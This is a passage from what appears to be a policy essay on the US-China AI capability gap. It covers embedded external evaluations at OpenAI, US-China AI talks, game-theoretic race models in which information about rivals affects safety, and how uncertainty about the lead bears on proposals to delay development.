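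OpenAI followed on 16 November by announcing embedded assessments by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo has a team of six at the company for four months and may publicly explain the limits of its access (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). Critics consider the programme narrower than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the internal messaging system (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026),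 in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but agrees that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

Both programmes are about risk, and neither company has asked its evaluators to date the American frontier. Doing so would require little extra disclosure. An evaluator who had watched a model in training could report when it first passed a public benchmark level, without describing how it works. Companies may still object, since competitors could learn from the date how far ahead they are. Evaluators in American laboratories can also reduce only the uncertainty about American hold-back time, because they learn nothing about a hidden Chinese model.

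### The US-China dialogue

Only an arrangement that includes China could narrow the uncertainty on both sides. In September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He added that they had agreed to set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents.

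Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He announced no joint testing of models and said American laboratories had to keep their technological lead. In its account, China promised more cooperation on AI, but the meeting produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

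Exchanging testing methods would help even if the two governments ran no joint tests. If both scored their own models on the same kinds of task with the same budgets, their results would be easier to compare. This would reduce accidental errors but not deliberate ones, because neither government could check the other's honesty about closed or unreleased models.

### Whether knowing the gap makes a race safer

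A more accurate estimate doesn't necessarily improve safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which information about rivals can increase the danger. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can improve its chances by cutting precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts everyone.

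A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means that capability matters more than risk-taking.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. At that level, the second team no longer gains by taking more risks to overtake the leader. If e = 1, a lead of 0.6 gives a safety level of 0.6 and a 40 percent risk of disaster, while a lead of 0.1 gives a 90 percent risk.

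When teams know only their own capability, a strong team can expect to win and stays careful, even if a rival happens to be close behind. For two teams, the paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity e | Capability range μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is always safest in this model, but companies that test their own systems every day can't realistically choose it. The practical choice is between the last two columns. Publishing rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous in the first row and safer in the second.

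The model also assumes that the most capable team, after its choice of safety, wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption. They give state i a performance of k = x − s, where x is its capability, and let it win against state j with probability

e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ))

The number m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 2, a state that is ahead by 0.1 wins 55 percent of the time, so luck matters a great deal. If m is 20, it wins 88 percent of the time.

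Public information leads rivals to compete less if it shows they are far apart, but to cut safety to get ahead if it shows they are close. In the paper's main example, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is riskier than private information when m is above 6 and safer when it is below. At m = 6, a rival with a lead of 0.1 wins 65 percent of the time. When m is lower, the race is less decisive, and cutting precautions gives too small an advantage to be worthwhile, even against a close rival.

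The paper illustrates the argument with four historical cases:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities private | South Africa's nuclear weapons programme: low risk | intercontinental missile race: high risk |
| Capabilities public | space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

In the missile race, Americans' belief that the Soviets were ahead encouraged a rapid build-up, and the US had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965. The researchers chose the four cases themselves, so the cases can illustrate a theory but not test it. South Africa was also hardly racing anyone, so its case is weak evidence that secrecy between close rivals is safe.

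Nobody has measured m for AI. It would be high if a few months' lead allowed one country to automate AI research and stay ahead permanently, and low if the follower could copy most advances within a year. A government that believes m is high has a reason to keep a narrow gap secret. But public figures for the gap between the US and China already exist, and a wrong figure can be worse than none. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues with e = 1, a leader ahead by 0.6 that believes the gap is 0.1 will choose a safety level of 0.1. News reports that the American lead is gone could reduce safety in the same way if the lead is really several months.

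Negotiators also need at least a rough estimate of the gap, because its size affects what rivals can agree on. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of winning are high, whether the two can avoid a race depends on the gap between them.

### Which decisions depend on a month or two

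The worked estimate can show how robust a decision is. Suppose a rule delays American developers while Chinese developers continue at the same speed. The table assumes normally distributed errors and gives the chance that the lead in existing models exceeds the delay, first for the estimate of 7.5 ± 2.3 months and then for an estimate two months lower.

| Delay | Lead of 7.5 ± 2.3 months | Lead of 5.5 ± 2.3 months |
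|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 99% | 94% |
| 4 months | 94% | 74% |
| 6 months | 74% | 41% |
| 8 months | 41% | 14% |
| 12 months | 2% | under 1% |

A two-month approval process would almost certainly leave the US ahead on either estimate. This weakens David Sacks's argument that every month counts, at least if the goal is only to stay ahead. Someone who thinks each month of lead matters in itself can still object to losing two. But the lead is very unlikely to be long enough for the "extra year or two" that Dario Amodei would like for safety work, and a better measurement would hardly change that.

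For delays of about six months, however, a two-month error in the estimate turns a likely American lead into a likely Chinese one. Such an error can also change the outcome of any rule with a threshold near six months, such as a policy that lets a company pause only while its country is at least that far ahead. Officials who want such a rule should pay for better measurements first, or choose a threshold well away from the estimate. If distillation passes part of the delay on to Chinese developers, the lead shrinks by less than the table assumes.

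Some preparations are worthwhile at any point in the range. A power company that needs 18 months to replace vulnerable equipment should start now, whether Chinese open-weight models match today's best American models at hacking in three months or in twelve.
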